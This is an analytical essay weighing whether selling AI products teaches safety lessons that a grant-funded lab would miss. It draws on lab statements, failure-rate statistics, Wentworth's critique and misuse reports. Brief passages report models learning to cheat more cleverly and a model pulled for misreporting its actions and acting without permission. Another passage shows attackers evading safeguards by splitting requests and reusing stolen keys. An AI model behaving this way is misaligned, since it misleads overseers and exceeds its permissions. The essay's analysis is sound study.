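# Whether commercial deployment gives AI labs safety lessons that a grant-funded lab would lack

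## The claim and the alternative it is compared with

Large language models are AI systems that write text and computer code and, increasingly, take actions on a computer in response to written instructions. The companies that build the strongest ones, including OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, also sell them. They earn money from subscriptions, in some cases from advertising, and from other firms that pay to build software on their models through an application programming interface (API). Commercial deployment means offering a model to customers in any of these ways.

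The same companies employ people to prevent harm from users who want to do damage and from models that behave in ways their makers did not intend. Both companies hold that selling products improves this safety work, because public use reveals problems that a laboratory would miss. Philanthropy or public money could instead fund an AI lab with nothing to sell. Whether that lab would miss important safety lessons depends on how much of the learning comes from having users and how much from having paying customers.

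### The case as developers state it

OpenAI has made the case most fully. *Our approach to AI safety* (2023) argued that "there is a limit to what we can learn in a lab", since nobody can predict all the ways people will use or abuse a system. The company said that it therefore releases new systems to a gradually widening group of people. It offers its most capable models through its own services and API, where its staff can watch for misuse and act on it. OpenAI calls this practice iterative deployment, which means releasing a series of gradually stronger models and using lessons from each release to make the next one safer. Another OpenAI post from 2023, *Planning for AGI and beyond*, linked the practice to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI systems that are generally smarter than humans. It argued that deploying weaker versions first makes it less likely that society gets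 only "one shot to get it right".

In 2025, OpenAI restated the argument in *How we think about safety and alignment* by contrasting two views of AI progress. In the first, AGI arrives in a sudden jump, and developers can only practise for that moment and treat today's systems with more caution than their power seems to warrant. In the second, progress is continuous, and developers make the next system safe by learning from the current one, so "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". The argument therefore assumes that the next model will resemble the present one closely enough for the lessons to carry over. Critics dispute that assumption, and OpenAI itself hedges it, describing insights from earlier models or different training methods as useful but not definitive.

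OpenAI's example of the older, more cautious attitude is GPT-2, a 2019 language model. The company at first released only a smaller version because it feared that people would use the full one to generate deceptive or abusive text. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, now regards that fear as misplaced, and says in *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) that the episode led the company to discover iterative deployment. Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research there, argued that the gradual release of GPT-2 already was iterative deployment, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory*. If he is right, the practice began without customers, because OpenAI never sold GPT-2 and eventually put the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) online for anyone to download.

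In his essay, Altman also defended iterative deployment on the ground that society needs time to contend with, understand and integrate each new level of AI capability. This may be a good reason to release models step by step, but a developer could give the public that time without learning anything about its own model.

Anthropic has mostly given reasons other than customer feedback for building and deploying its models. *Core views on AI safety* (2023) argues that safety research has to be done on "frontier" models, the most capable ones in existence, because some dangers may appear only in systems near human level and some safety methods work only on large models. It calls empirical evidence the company's main source of ground truth, but says this evidence comes mostly from computational experiments, meaning the training and evaluation of models, and doesn't mention customers as a source.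 Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and chose to use it for safety research before offering it to the public. It began deploying Claude once the gap between its model and the best publicly available ones had narrowed, a reason that concerns the pace of the field and has little to do with feedback.

According to Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out the values the company wants its models to have, sales allow the company to do research on frontier models and give it more influence over policy and industry norms. The need for revenue is a separate argument for products, since it would hold even if the lab learned nothing from its users.

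Anthropic also makes the learning argument, but more briefly. *Making AI systems you can rely on* describes applying the company's research to its products and feeding the insights back into the research. Anthropic gave a more specific reason when it introduced Clio, a tool that sorts large numbers of real conversations into topics without showing them to its analysts. It wrote in *Clio* (2024) that evaluations and red teams "rely on knowing what to look for in advance".

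### Three claims inside the argument

These statements run together three claims that could be true or false separately.

One claimed safety lesson from commercial deployment is how people actually misuse a model. In its 2023 post, OpenAI contrasted the real ways people misuse its systems with "theories about what misuse might look like". In an earlier review, *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), the company said that deployment had taught it far more than research alone could have. No developer has tested this by comparison, since none has operated the same model with and without a product.

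Another kind of lesson concerns failures that are too rare or strange for tests to catch, and that can happen without anyone intending harm. For example, a model may give dangerous advice only in the fortieth turn of a conversation, or only when a request mixes two languages. Testers who do not think of these conditions will not test for them.

The last part of the claim is that lessons from one release reach the next model. OpenAI has listed a "data flywheel for continued safety improvement" among its safety measures. Its clearest general example is factual accuracy. In the 2023 post, OpenAI said that ChatGPT answers flagged by users as incorrect were a main source of data for improving GPT-4, and that GPT-4 was 40% more likely than its predecessor, GPT-3.5, to produce factual content. The two models differed in many other ways, so the figure does not isolate what the flags contributed.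 OpenAI also did not say whether the flags came from subscribers or free users.

The loop claim is more demanding than the other two. A company can learn of a fraud scheme, close the accounts and write a new rule without changing how it trains its models. That makes the current product safer but may do nothing for the next system.

### What a product bundles together

A product gives a developer five things at once, and people who argue about deployment often treat them as one.

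People who use a model for their own purposes, such as correcting a résumé or repairing a program, bring details that a tester would not invent, and they will complain or leave if the answer is bad. A lab can have such users without charging them, but payment does affect which uses it sees. A firm that connects a model to its accounts or code and lets it carry out many steps with tools (agentic use) will probably want a contract and technical support first. Lessons that only a commercial product supplies seem most likely to come from this kind of use, though that is a guess about how firms behave.

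Rare failures are more likely to appear in a larger number of conversations. If a failure occurs independently in a fraction $p$ of conversations, the chance that $n$ conversations contain at least one case is $1-(1-p)^n$. For a failure that occurs once in 100,000 conversations, a test of 10,000 has a 9.5% chance of containing it, 300,000 conversations have a 95% chance, and a million will almost certainly contain several cases. Applying the formula to tests assumes that test conversations resemble real ones. If the trigger never comes up in testing, $p$ is zero there and more tests of the same kind will not help, so failures with unusual triggers are harder to find than failures that are merely rare. A person or automated system must also notice the failure among the million conversations. Payment matters here only because answering millions of people costs money. When Anthropic used Clio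 to study a million conversations, it drew them from both the free and paid tiers of its chat site.

Hostile users, such as fraudsters and spammers, have something to gain, keep trying, and adapt to new defences. Any open and useful service attracts them. Charging for the service may even keep some of them away, and payment records may help a developer trace those who stay.

*The ability to see what happens* comes from running the model on one's own servers. A lab that hosts a free service has it, while a lab that publishes a model's weights gives most of it up, because other people then run the model on their own machines. Selling can also limit what a lab sees. Anthropic leaves certain accounts out of Clio's analysis, including trusted organisations whose contracts bar the company from retaining their data. So the developer cannot study use by some of the business customers who might supply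 lessons that nobody else can.

A developer that hosts its model can retrain it, put a filter in front of it, suspend accounts or withdraw the model. A grant-funded lab that hosted its model could do the same.

Payment directly affects one of the five, because it attracts business uses, and indirectly affects another, because it helps cover the cost of serving many users. When it comes to hostile users and visibility, it may do as much harm as good.

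### From no use to a paid product

Several steps separate a model that only its research team has used from a product on sale. Developers often take more than one step at a time, and red teams keep working after a release.

1. A *red team* consists of people, or automated systems, whose job is to make a model misbehave so that the developer can fix the weakness.
2. *Internal use*, or internal deployment, means that the developer's own staff use the model for real work, before or without any outside release. OpenAI counts this as iterative deployment. OpenAI, in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), described how staff use of a model built for very long tasks revealed failures that its existing evaluations had not captured. The company paused access, built new evaluations from the failures, added safeguards and then restored limited access. No customer had used the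 model.
3. A *limited release* gives access to a chosen group, such as researchers or partner organisations. OpenAI began both GPT-3 and its successor series InstructGPT as private betas, and in 2025 OpenAI named trusted users and constrained environments as options for models whose risks become too great for ordinary release.
4. A *free public service* lets anyone use a hosted model without charge, with no subscription or advertising income behind it. The free tiers of commercial chatbots come close, but the companies run them partly to win subscribers or to show advertisements.
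5. A *paid product* is commercial deployment as defined above.

The steps supply the five ingredients in different measure:

| Step | Real purposes | Large numbers | Hostile users | Developer can see | Developer can change the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red team | No, the task is assigned | Only with automation | Imitated | Yes | Yes |
| Internal use | Yes, but only those of staff | No | Rarely | Yes | Yes |
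| Limited release | Yes, those of the chosen group | Seldom | Few, after screening | Depends on the terms | Yes, if hosted |
| Free public service | Yes | Yes, if someone pays for it | Yes | Yes, within privacy limits | Yes, if hosted |
| Paid product | Yes, including more business use | Yes | Yes | Partly, since contracts can forbid it | Yes, if hosted |

The biggest change comes when a lab moves from limited release to a free public service, because many strangers start using the system and some of them mean harm. Charging them changes much less. The free service is also the most expensive step for a lab with no sales, so such a lab may in practice stop at limited release, even though it could in principle have nearly every ingredient of commercial deployment.

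### The grant-funded lab

A grant-funded lab runs on philanthropic or public money and does not depend on selling a product. It may still let people use its models, at any of the first four steps. A lab's legal form does not determine whether it is grant-funded. In 2023 OpenAI described itself as governed by a non-profit, but it sold subscriptions and API access.

To isolate what a lab learns from deployment, the comparison must also give the grant-funded lab full control of a model about as capable as the commercial one. Anthropic argued in 2023 that API access is not enough for serious safety work on large models, because researchers must be able to retrain a model and examine its internals. Assuming the lab has such a model is generous, since it may not be able to afford one. Anthropic noted in the same post that training frontier systems then cost far less than the Hubble Space Telescope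 or the Large Hadron Collider, both publicly funded. But it also expected the computation behind the largest models to grow about a thousandfold over the following five years, so the comparison with Hubble is a poor guide to later budgets. A lab that cannot afford a frontier model will miss lessons because it lacks the model, regardless of what it would have learned from customers.

The test is to hold the model constant, remove the paid product, keep the other four steps, and ask which lessons disappear. If a lesson came from ChatGPT's subscribers but would have come just as soon from free users, it is evidence for having users, not for selling. A red team might find almost any failure given enough time and imagination, so the question is whether it would have found a particular failure before the model reached the people it could hurt.

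## Arguments about when use teaches safety and when it cannot

A public service is more likely than a red team to encounter rare failures because it handles far more conversations. If a failure occurs in one in 100,000 ordinary conversations, a red team's 5,000 conversations have only about a 5% chance of containing a case, while a popular chatbot handles the 300,000 needed for a 95% chance in well under a day. This is a good argument for letting many people use a model, but it applies only to failures that occur by chance and that somebody notices.

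### Counting rare failures

The earlier formula, $1-(1-p)^n$, also shows how many conversations give a 95% chance of at least one case. Set $(1-p)^n = 0.05$ and take logarithms:

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

The approximation works because $\ln 0.05$ is about −3 and, when $p$ is small, $\ln(1-p)$ is about $-p$.

By the same rule, a tester who sees no failures in $n$ conversations can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below $3/n$. After 5,000 conversations without a failure, the rate could still be as high as 6 in 10,000, which would mean 600 failures a day on a service that handles a million conversations a day.

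For a failure with a rate of one in 100,000, the chances rise like this:

| Conversations | Chance of at least one case | Average number of cases |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 4.9% | 0.05 |
| 100,000 | 63% | 1 |
| 200,000 | 86% | 2 |
| 300,000 | 95% | 3 |
| 1,000,000 | 99.995% | 10 |

The first 100,000 conversations account for most of the chance of seeing this failure. The next 100,000 add 23 percentage points, and the 100,000 after that add 9. Beyond a million, more conversations add almost nothing to that chance. They can still reveal rarer failures, but a failure that is ten times rarer takes ten times as many conversations to find.

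If a small lab handles so few conversations that a failure never occurs, the failure hasn't hurt any of its users. But the lab also misses a lesson that would matter if someone later offered the model to hundreds of millions of people.

Large numbers of conversations stay useful for longer when a developer wants to check a fix. To tell whether a fix has halved a failure rate of one in 100,000, by the usual statistical standards (a 5% risk of a false positive and an 80% chance of detecting a real change), the developer needs nearly five million ordinary conversations with the old version and as many with the new one. A widely used product reaches that number quickly, but a pilot with chosen users may never reach it. If the developer knows what triggers the failure, its staff can deliberately provoke it and compare the two versions with a few hundred tests.

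All of this assumes that somebody notices each failure. If users or filters catch only a share $d$ of the cases, the number of conversations needed rises to about $3/(pd)$. A company that relies on complaints, and hears about one failure in a hundred, needs 30 million conversations to learn what a small lab could learn by examining all of its 300,000. If the lab used an automated filter that wrongly flagged 1% of harmless conversations, a person would have to read about 3,000 false alarms along with the three real cases. A small team could do that in a few weeks, so careful reading can make up for a good deal of missing scale.

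The failure rate in ordinary use is a poor guide to the risk from determined attackers, because they adapt their requests until one works. Someone who wants a model's help with a fraud tries one wording, sees how the model refuses, and changes the wording. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, 300 attempts give a 95% chance of at least one success, however rare the successful wording is among ordinary users. The attacker can then reuse that wording and share it, so a failure that almost never happened may become common within days.

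Red teams can direct their search in the same way. If testers can guess the kind of conversation in which a failure is 100 times more common, their 5,000 conversations have a 99% chance of producing it instead of 5%. The need for that guess supports Anthropic's remark that testers must know what to look for in advance. Real users supply the cases nobody guessed. Developers have also begun to forecast failure rates before release by replaying old conversations to new models, but this method requires them to have those conversations already.

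Payment enters these calculations only through the cost of serving so many people.

### Aircraft and Linux

Podcast host Dwarkesh Patel gave the best-known version of the engineering argument in a November 2025 interview with Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder and its former chief scientist, who left in 2024 to found Safe Superintelligence. Patel said he couldn't think of another field of engineering in which people made the finished product safer mostly by thinking about how to make it safe. Aircraft crash far less often per mile than they did decades ago, and bugs in Linux are much harder to find. He attributed this to people using these systems, noticing the failures and correcting them. He saw no reason for advanced AI to be different, and added that nobody can yet picture what people will do with it.

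Both examples are good evidence that use teaches safety, but weaker evidence that selling a product does. Linux is free, and anyone may read its source code and send in a correction. Many contributors work for companies that earn money from it, but a person who reports a bug need not be anyone's customer. Airlines do sell tickets, but much of what the industry knows about crashes comes from public investigators who publish their findings, so all manufacturers can learn from one manufacturer's accident. An AI company has no comparable duty to tell its competitors what it learns from its customers.

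The analogy also depends on conditions that AI may not meet. An AI failure may go unnoticed, unlike a plane crash. A programmer who finds a fault in Linux can usually trace it to particular lines of code and change them, whereas a developer who retrains a model to stop one bad behaviour can't tell from the weights whether the behaviour has gone. And engineers have been able to build better aircraft after every crash, but the two sides disagree about whether people would get the chance to learn from a failure of very powerful AI.

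In aviation, too, some of the learning comes before use. Manufacturers test an aircraft extensively, and regulators certify the design, before it carries paying passengers. Aviation's record therefore supports testing followed by use, with public scrutiny of both. A grant-funded lab could follow that order as well as a company could.

### Sutskever's plan to skip the product

Safe Superintelligence set out to operate without customers. Its founding statement, *Superintelligence is within reach*, describes a "straight-shot" lab with one goal and one product, a safe superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than people. The company said it would keep safety ahead of capabilities, which would let it "scale in peace".

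When Patel asked whether this was still the plan, Sutskever said "Maybe" and argued both sides. In favour, he said that companies in the market have to join a rat race that forces difficult trade-offs, and that it would be good to come out only when ready. He also argued that rival labs raise much more money but spend a lot of it on running models for users, on sales staff and engineers, and on research into product features, so the gap in what remains for research is smaller than it looks. Patel replied that, by public estimates, OpenAI was spending $5–6 billion a year on experiments alone, more than the $3 billion Safe Superintelligence had raised in total at the time.

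There is some evidence that products crowd out safety work. Sutskever and Jan Leike led OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied the long-term risks of superintelligence. When Leike resigned in 2024, he wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*, recalls that half a dozen people familiar with the team told Fortune that OpenAI never gave it the 20% of the company's computing power it had promised. These accounts come from people on one side of a dispute, but the harm to safety work they describe has to be weighed against whatever a lab learns about safety from its customers.

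Sutskever's argument against a straight shot to superintelligence was that the world needs to see powerful AI, because reading an essay about it is not the same as watching it work. He said the plan might change because superintelligence might take a long time to arrive, and because he saw real value in the best AI being out in the world and having an effect. Later in the interview he said that over the past year he had come to put more weight on deploying AI incrementally and ahead of time, which might affect his company's plans. He added that even a straight shot would end in a gradual release, and that the only question was what to release first.

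He changed his mind mainly because he thinks that almost nobody, including most people who work on AI, can imagine systems much stronger than today's, and that seeing them will push governments, the public and rival companies to take safety seriously. This is close to Altman's argument that society needs time to adjust. People sometimes cite his change of mind as evidence for learning from customers, but a lab could show people stronger systems through public demonstrations or a free service.

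Sutskever expects a superintelligence to resemble a very able 15-year-old who knows little at first and is sent out to become a programmer or a doctor. Deployment would then include a period of trial and error in which the model itself learns. If he is right, the model would change after its pre-release tests, and only experience with it at work would show how. What developers learn from use would therefore matter much more than it does for today's models. The work need not be for paying clients, although firms and hospitals would be obvious places to find it.

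### Where Safe Superintelligence stands

Safe Superintelligence is the nearest thing to a large experiment in building advanced AI without customers, but venture capital firms have funded it from the start, so it is not a grant-funded lab. Safe Superintelligence (2025) lists Andreessen Horowitz, Sequoia and DST Global among the backers of its first $1 billion, raised in September 2024. In July 2026, NVIDIA (2026) announced that it had also invested and would supply enough hardware to increase the company's computing power about tenfold. The announcement did not give the sum. Bloomberg put it at $5 billion, according to eWeek's *Nvidia Backs Ilya Sutskever’s SSI With Reported $5B Investment* (2026), which would bring the total raised to roughly $8 billion.

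Safe Superintelligence still has nothing on the market. FutureSearch's *Will Safe Superintelligence Inc. (SSI) publicly release or announce any AI model* (2026), a forecast dated 14 November, found no model, product, paper or public demonstration in the company's 29 months and gave a 5% chance of one before the end of the year. No release had been reported by early December. An earlier forecast, FutureSearch's *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?* (2026), gave a 42% chance that the company would show the public nothing through the end of 2028.

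Sutskever's lab has no product but still faces commercial pressure. In August 2026 one of its investors, Gavin Baker, said that its first model was about to appear, and the Israeli business newspaper Globes reported that some backers were thought to be pressing Sutskever to show progress towards a launch. No launch followed. Investors who have put in billions eventually expect a return, whereas the funders of a grant-funded lab may want results but have no claim to a financial return.

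The company has so far told outsiders very little, so they cannot tell whether its researchers have missed safety lessons for lack of users or discovered anything because nobody was hurrying them. Evidence on the deployment argument may come sooner from other new research companies. Singh's *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* cites a count by The Economist of 29 such labs founded over two years. Fewer than 35% had released commercial offerings, while slightly more than half had published code.

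### Wentworth's case against relying on iteration

John Wentworth, a researcher in AI alignment (the work of making AI systems act as people intend), has a more basic objection to learning from each release. He thinks that if building AI, noticing problems and fixing them is enough to make advanced AI safe, humanity will probably be fine without special effort, so safety researchers should concentrate on situations where that cycle breaks down. He is nearly certain it will break down for AI at or above human level.

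Learning from use can fail when problems stay hidden. Many developers train their models partly on human ratings (reinforcement learning from human feedback), so the models learn to produce whatever raters approve of. Raters penalise the faults they can see. Wentworth argues that this makes the remaining faults harder to see, and that nobody can iterate on a problem they don't know about. Similarly, Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method, claims in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) that models penalised for cheating sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly instead of stopping.

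Use can also fail to reveal a problem that nobody thinks to look for. Suppose someone asks an AI to design a cheap, simple fusion generator, and the design works. If nobody has already asked whether a hobbyist could turn it into a bomb, satisfied customers will not raise the question. Wentworth doubts that asking the AI which questions matter would help much, because people who can't judge the answers can't rely on them, and acting even once on malicious advice could do damage that no later version would undo.

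The remaining danger is that problems arrive too fast. If AI systems suddenly became much more capable, developers would have to get the first dangerous one right at the first attempt. A commenter on Wentworth's essay argued that the important factor is whether the harm can be reversed, and Wentworth accepted the correction. Repeated attempts will eventually find a solution if one exists, but not necessarily before the deadline, and slower progress only allows more attempts. The task also changes as the systems grow more capable, so developers are never quite practising on the problem they will finally face.

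The best reply in the comments was that Wentworth had set up a false choice between a cycle that works and one that fails, when success may be a matter of degree. Ordinary feedback could move developers some way towards safety, and in some plausible middle cases, finding particular failures early gives researchers the examples they need to invent better methods. Wentworth answered that such cases are rare. He argued that this sort of improvement happens anyway, because customers complain about faults, engineers routinely file bug reports, and companies profit from fixing the problems, so extra work on it adds little.

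According to that answer, products do produce safety lessons, but nobody needs to fund them. If commercial companies will fix the visible faults anyway, a grant-funded lab does more good by working on the hidden ones. But companies fix faults in their own models and publish only some of what they learn, so a grant-funded lab can't rely on them for the rest.

Another commenter defended the market more directly, arguing that organisations that hide their problems lose customers, revenue or elections, and other organisations take their place. This is one of the few replies that favours products in particular, since paying customers can take their money elsewhere. The argument works only for problems that customers notice. Other readers doubted that it carries over from companies to the AI systems themselves. A company is made up of people with different aims who can leave when it goes wrong,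 and an AI system may have no equivalent.

A third reader pointed out that researchers can sometimes restate a problem that is hard to solve by iteration so that they can iterate on it, for instance as a simplified puzzle where they can test solutions and look for counterexamples. Wentworth agreed that making hidden things visible is one of the main approaches, and said this was the main reason to value interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. Interpretability work requires full access to the model but does not require customers.

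So Wentworth's objection counts against learning from use in general, because free users are no better than subscribers at reporting what they can't see. It also applies to red teams to the extent that they judge a model only by its answers. OpenAI's current position concedes some of the point. Its *People must remain in control of the future* states that models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable, and proposes requiring developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they pass each new capability threshold. Experience with earlier models can contribute to that demonstration, but experience with the new model comes too late.

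### Large steps between models

Robert Trager, who co-directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, made a narrower criticism when OpenAI restated its position in 2025. He told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when a developer releases very often and changes little each time. He was not quite convinced by OpenAI's argument that its steps would be small, since some of its systems could differ greatly from earlier ones.

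A recent case suggests that even a small update can make a model less safe. In September 2026 OpenAI dropped the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra, whose version number implied a minor update to a flagship model released less than a month earlier. Zvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes a Wall Street Journal report in which OpenAI's head of safety systems explained why. The new model was more deceptive than its predecessor, in that it wasn't always honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. It also pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools when that might be unsafe. OpenAI's staff found these problems through internal testing, before any customer had the model.

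Trager's condition applies to any lesson meant to carry over from one model to the next. What a red team learned about last year's model may be out of date too. But a red team can test the new model before anyone outside the lab uses it, while the developer can learn from public use only after release. Commercial companies may even satisfy the condition better than a grant-funded lab would, because they have a reason to release often. The same reason can push them to release before they have absorbed the lessons from the previous model.

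### Exposing the public, and the comparison with medicine

Hamza Chaudhry, who works on AI and national security at the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, told Nolan that gradual rollouts may expose the world to harmful capabilities and behaviour before developers have fully dealt with them. He called OpenAI's approach "reckless experimenting on the public" and said that no other industry would be allowed to do it.

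A free service run on public money would face the same objection, since its users and the people targeted by fraudsters who use it are also members of the public. But a company with revenue at stake has a reason to release sooner and to more people, and finds it harder to withdraw a model its customers depend on. It may also have more money to spend on monitoring for problems, so charging for access could raise or lower this risk. OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2, which earned it nothing, shows that a lab can widen access slowly when no customers are waiting.

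Drug trials are a way to learn from use without depending on sales. Before a regulator decides whether a new drug may go on sale, the company typically gives it to between 20 and 100 people, then to a few hundred, and then to between 300 and 3,000. The participants have agreed to take part and don't normally pay for the drug, and doctors monitor them. Public bodies and charities fund some trials.

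However, the comparison with drugs still leaves room for learning after release, because some dangers are too rare for any trial of reasonable size to detect. If 3,000 people take a drug and none of them has a particular side effect, the rule of three allows the company to conclude only that the side effect probably affects fewer than one person in 1,000. Regulators therefore keep collecting reports of harm once doctors are prescribing the drug to millions, and this wider use does reveal some of the rare dangers.

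AI fits the pattern imperfectly. A developer may replace its model every few months, which would mean repeating the trial each time, whereas a drug stays the same after its trial. Some users also deliberately try to make models misbehave, which patients don't do with drugs. Still, a grant-funded lab could recruit 3,000 people who understood the risks and follow a hundred conversations with each of them. That would provide the 300,000 conversations needed for a good chance of catching a failure that occurs once in 100,000. The participants would need to have varied enough lives and purposes to represent the public, and volunteers for an AI safety study probably don't include many fraudsters.

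## Misuse and failures reported from products on sale

OpenAI began giving developers and researchers access to GPT-3 through its API in June 2020. In 2022, OpenAI said that over the first two years it had caught hundreds of people and groups trying to misuse the model, often in ways it had not prepared for. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google now regularly report the misuse they find, and OpenAI and Anthropic have also estimated how often conversations with ordinary users show signs of crisis or harm. Nearly all the direct evidence about what labs learn from deployment comes from these companies.

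### OpenAI's first two years of selling access

OpenAI's staff had studied malicious uses of AI since 2018, particularly influence operations, which are campaigns that try to sway public opinion while hiding who runs them. They designed their first usage rules and detection tools mainly to catch misleading political text, and malicious software written by Codex, the company's programming model. They then found people using GPT-3 to write spam for dubious medical products and to act out racist fantasies. OpenAI had not foreseen some of this misuse, and some that it had foreseen was more common than it expected.

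A red team could have produced medical spam on request, but OpenAI could not have learned from it how many people would want such spam. OpenAI would have learned this from any service open to the public, free or paid.

OpenAI had also capped the length of the texts GPT-3 would write, because earlier influence operations had used long misleading articles written by hand. A pilot study of longer texts indicated that the caps had little effect on how often users broke the rules. The company came to believe that short posts might be the greater risk, since they can make misleading content look popular. OpenAI needed real users to test the caps, but the pilot included only a small number of customers. A lab with no product could have run the same pilot as a limited release, provided that some of the people it chose were inclined to break the rules.

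Academic tests were also a poor guide. Some used multiple-choice questions or wording unlike real requests, and some left out kinds of text that OpenAI had found to accompany misuse, such as erotic content. The company devised its own measures and built classifiers, programs that sort text into categories, to detect content that broke its rules. It then used these classifiers to filter its training data. In this case, a lesson from deployment did affect how later models were trained, although OpenAI gave no figure for how much safer the filtering made them.

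For much of this period, OpenAI kept a waiting list for the API, and it dropped the list only after it was confident that it could detect and respond to misuse. So it learned many of its early lessons when the API was closer to a limited release than a mass product. Research also benefited customers. OpenAI created InstructGPT to make progress on long-term alignment, without a commercial motive, and developers overwhelmingly preferred it to plain GPT-3.

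### Who has misused the models since then

The influence operations that OpenAI had prepared for did occur. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) states that by October 2025 the company had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks since it began public threat reporting in February 2024. They included scammers and authoritarian governments trying to control their populations. A year later, Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026) reported that the company had exposed a Russian operation that used ChatGPT to help run a fake research organisation in Latin America, whose local employees apparently did not know who was behind it. OpenAI rated the operation 5 on its six-point scale, the highest rating it has given, according to Business Today's *OpenAI bans Russian and Iranian accounts over AI powered fake news campaigns*.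 OpenAI's early forecast was therefore incomplete rather than wrong, since a lab that relied on theory would have prepared for propaganda several years early but missed the spam.

Scams are the other common subject of OpenAI's reports. Help Net Security's *OpenAI reveals how criminals used ChatGPT to run scams* (2026) describes a network, probably based in Cambodia, that used ChatGPT to invent online personas and translate messages for romance, investment and gambling frauds. The scammers also used it for office work, such as recording their workers' debts and fines, and some conversations suggested that people were there against their will. A tester asked to imitate a fraudster would write the romantic messages but probably wouldn't think of the record-keeping. Knowing about the record-keeping may help the police more than it helps anyone make a model safer, but it could also show developers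 which routine-looking requests tend to accompany fraud.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers fewer ordinary scams and more state activity. It describes cases that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, involving hacking, influence operations, surveillance, fraud, biology, conventional weapons and the copying of its models by rival developers. Those responsible included suspected state agents, spyware companies, propaganda offices and politically motivated individuals. In most of the hacking cases, the AI carried out or coordinated the work itself, while people chose the targets and looked through what it had stolen.

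Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) described a large extortion scheme that used Claude Code, the company's programming agent. It also described a criminal with only basic coding skills who sold ransomware written by AI. Anthropic also analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for hacking-related misuse in the year to March 2026. It concluded that high-risk users now differ from low-risk ones in how they organise AI systems to work together, and no longer in technical skill.

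Google's researchers similarly reported in September 2026 that attackers were moving from simple requests to AI agents that plan and run operations, according to Mitchell (2026) in *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops*. They found that AI had made influence operators more productive at translation and at inventing personas, but they had not seen anyone successfully use interactive bots in a live influence campaign. In November, Google reported the first case it had seen of an AI agent turning security fixes into working attacks with no human involvement, according to *Google威脅情報報告*, a Chinese-language summary in the Hong Kong newspaper am730.

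Many of the people who taught Anthropic about the misuse of agents were not paying for the service. A hacktivist ran a month-long campaign on access keys stolen from legitimate customers, and criminals linked to a data-theft group used one victim's key for about three weeks. An Iranian group developed spying software on free accounts. Agentic use had seemed the likeliest source of lessons that only a commercial product supplies, and an agent that works around the clock does cost far more to run than a chat. But a foundation could have paid to run the service these attackers used.

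### How investigators found them

Most of Anthropic's cases began with its internal detection systems or investigations. In May 2026 a filter blocked a request for help with a grant application for work to make a virus more transmissible and better at evading immunity. The filter had already stopped every related exchange, but the applicants planned to do the work at a military institute, so staff looked further. They found a platform that let dozens of life scientists use AI models in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its service. Any lab that ran a model on its own servers and kept records could have done the same investigation.

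Operators working for Iranian propaganda institutions used foreign phone numbers and disguised their location, but repeatedly told Claude where they worked and what their jobs were. Red teams can't supply this kind of information, because their testers only pretend to work for such institutions.

Other evidence came from outside the companies. OpenAI began investigating a Cambodian scam operation after a lead from WhatsApp. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* lists intelligence partners and public sources alongside the company's own detection tools. In one influence case, Anthropic noticed that supposedly independent news sites had published almost identical articles within three minutes of each other. Anyone watching the sites could have seen that, but only Anthropic could connect them to a Claude account. Companies can also warn one another about such networks, and a lab without a product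 could join that exchange.

The hardest misuse to detect came as requests that each looked harmless. Claude refused nine out of ten of the Iranian spyware group's openly malicious requests, but Anthropic's safeguards worked less consistently when the group split the job into small pieces and spread them over later sessions. A Russian buyer trying to get round trade controls asked for supplier lists and quotations, as any purchasing clerk might. Testers who judge a model one conversation at a time won't find this weakness, but red teams that know about the tactic can easily imitate it. Real users were useful here because they thought of the tactic, but the spyware group used free accounts, so Anthropic didn't need paying customers to learn about it.

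A dating business provides a stronger case for commercial access. In two weeks of April 2026, an app studio used Claude to run more than 4,700 invented personas, which exchanged messages with at least 25,000 people who had been told that the service was entirely human. The studio's instructions to Claude resembled those of an ordinary role-play app, and no single exchange revealed the deception or the charges. The harm came from the service the studio built around the model. A developer can observe this kind of misuse only if outsiders build services on its model, and businesses are the most likely to do so. A grant-funded lab could offer free API access, but it would have had to pay for roughly 2.4 million messages in two weeks to observe this one case.

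Payment records didn't reliably identify the culprits, because the groups in Anthropic's cases used stolen credit cards, false identities and unauthorised resellers. When attackers used stolen keys, their activity appeared under the names of the customers who owned the keys.

### What the companies changed

OpenAI's June 2025 report, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, states that every operation the company disrupts helps it refine its defences. The most common response is to ban accounts, which seems to delay determined people without stopping them for long. After Anthropic shut down the platform serving the virologists, the operator regained access within days and resumed work within weeks using consumer subscriptions under new identities. One man in Bangladesh who produced fake news in bulk had gone through 29 accounts.

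Anthropic also built detectors for behaviour typical of the groups it had banned, so that it might recognise them under new names. It updated its classifiers after studying the 832 accounts, and after the weapons cases it introduced new ones to block work on high-yield explosives and weapons. These changes were mostly to the filters and account checks around the model, not to the model itself. Google (2026) reported strengthening its Gemini models themselves against misuse, as well as its security controls. The companies describe many new defences in their reports but rarely measure whether the misuse fell afterwards.

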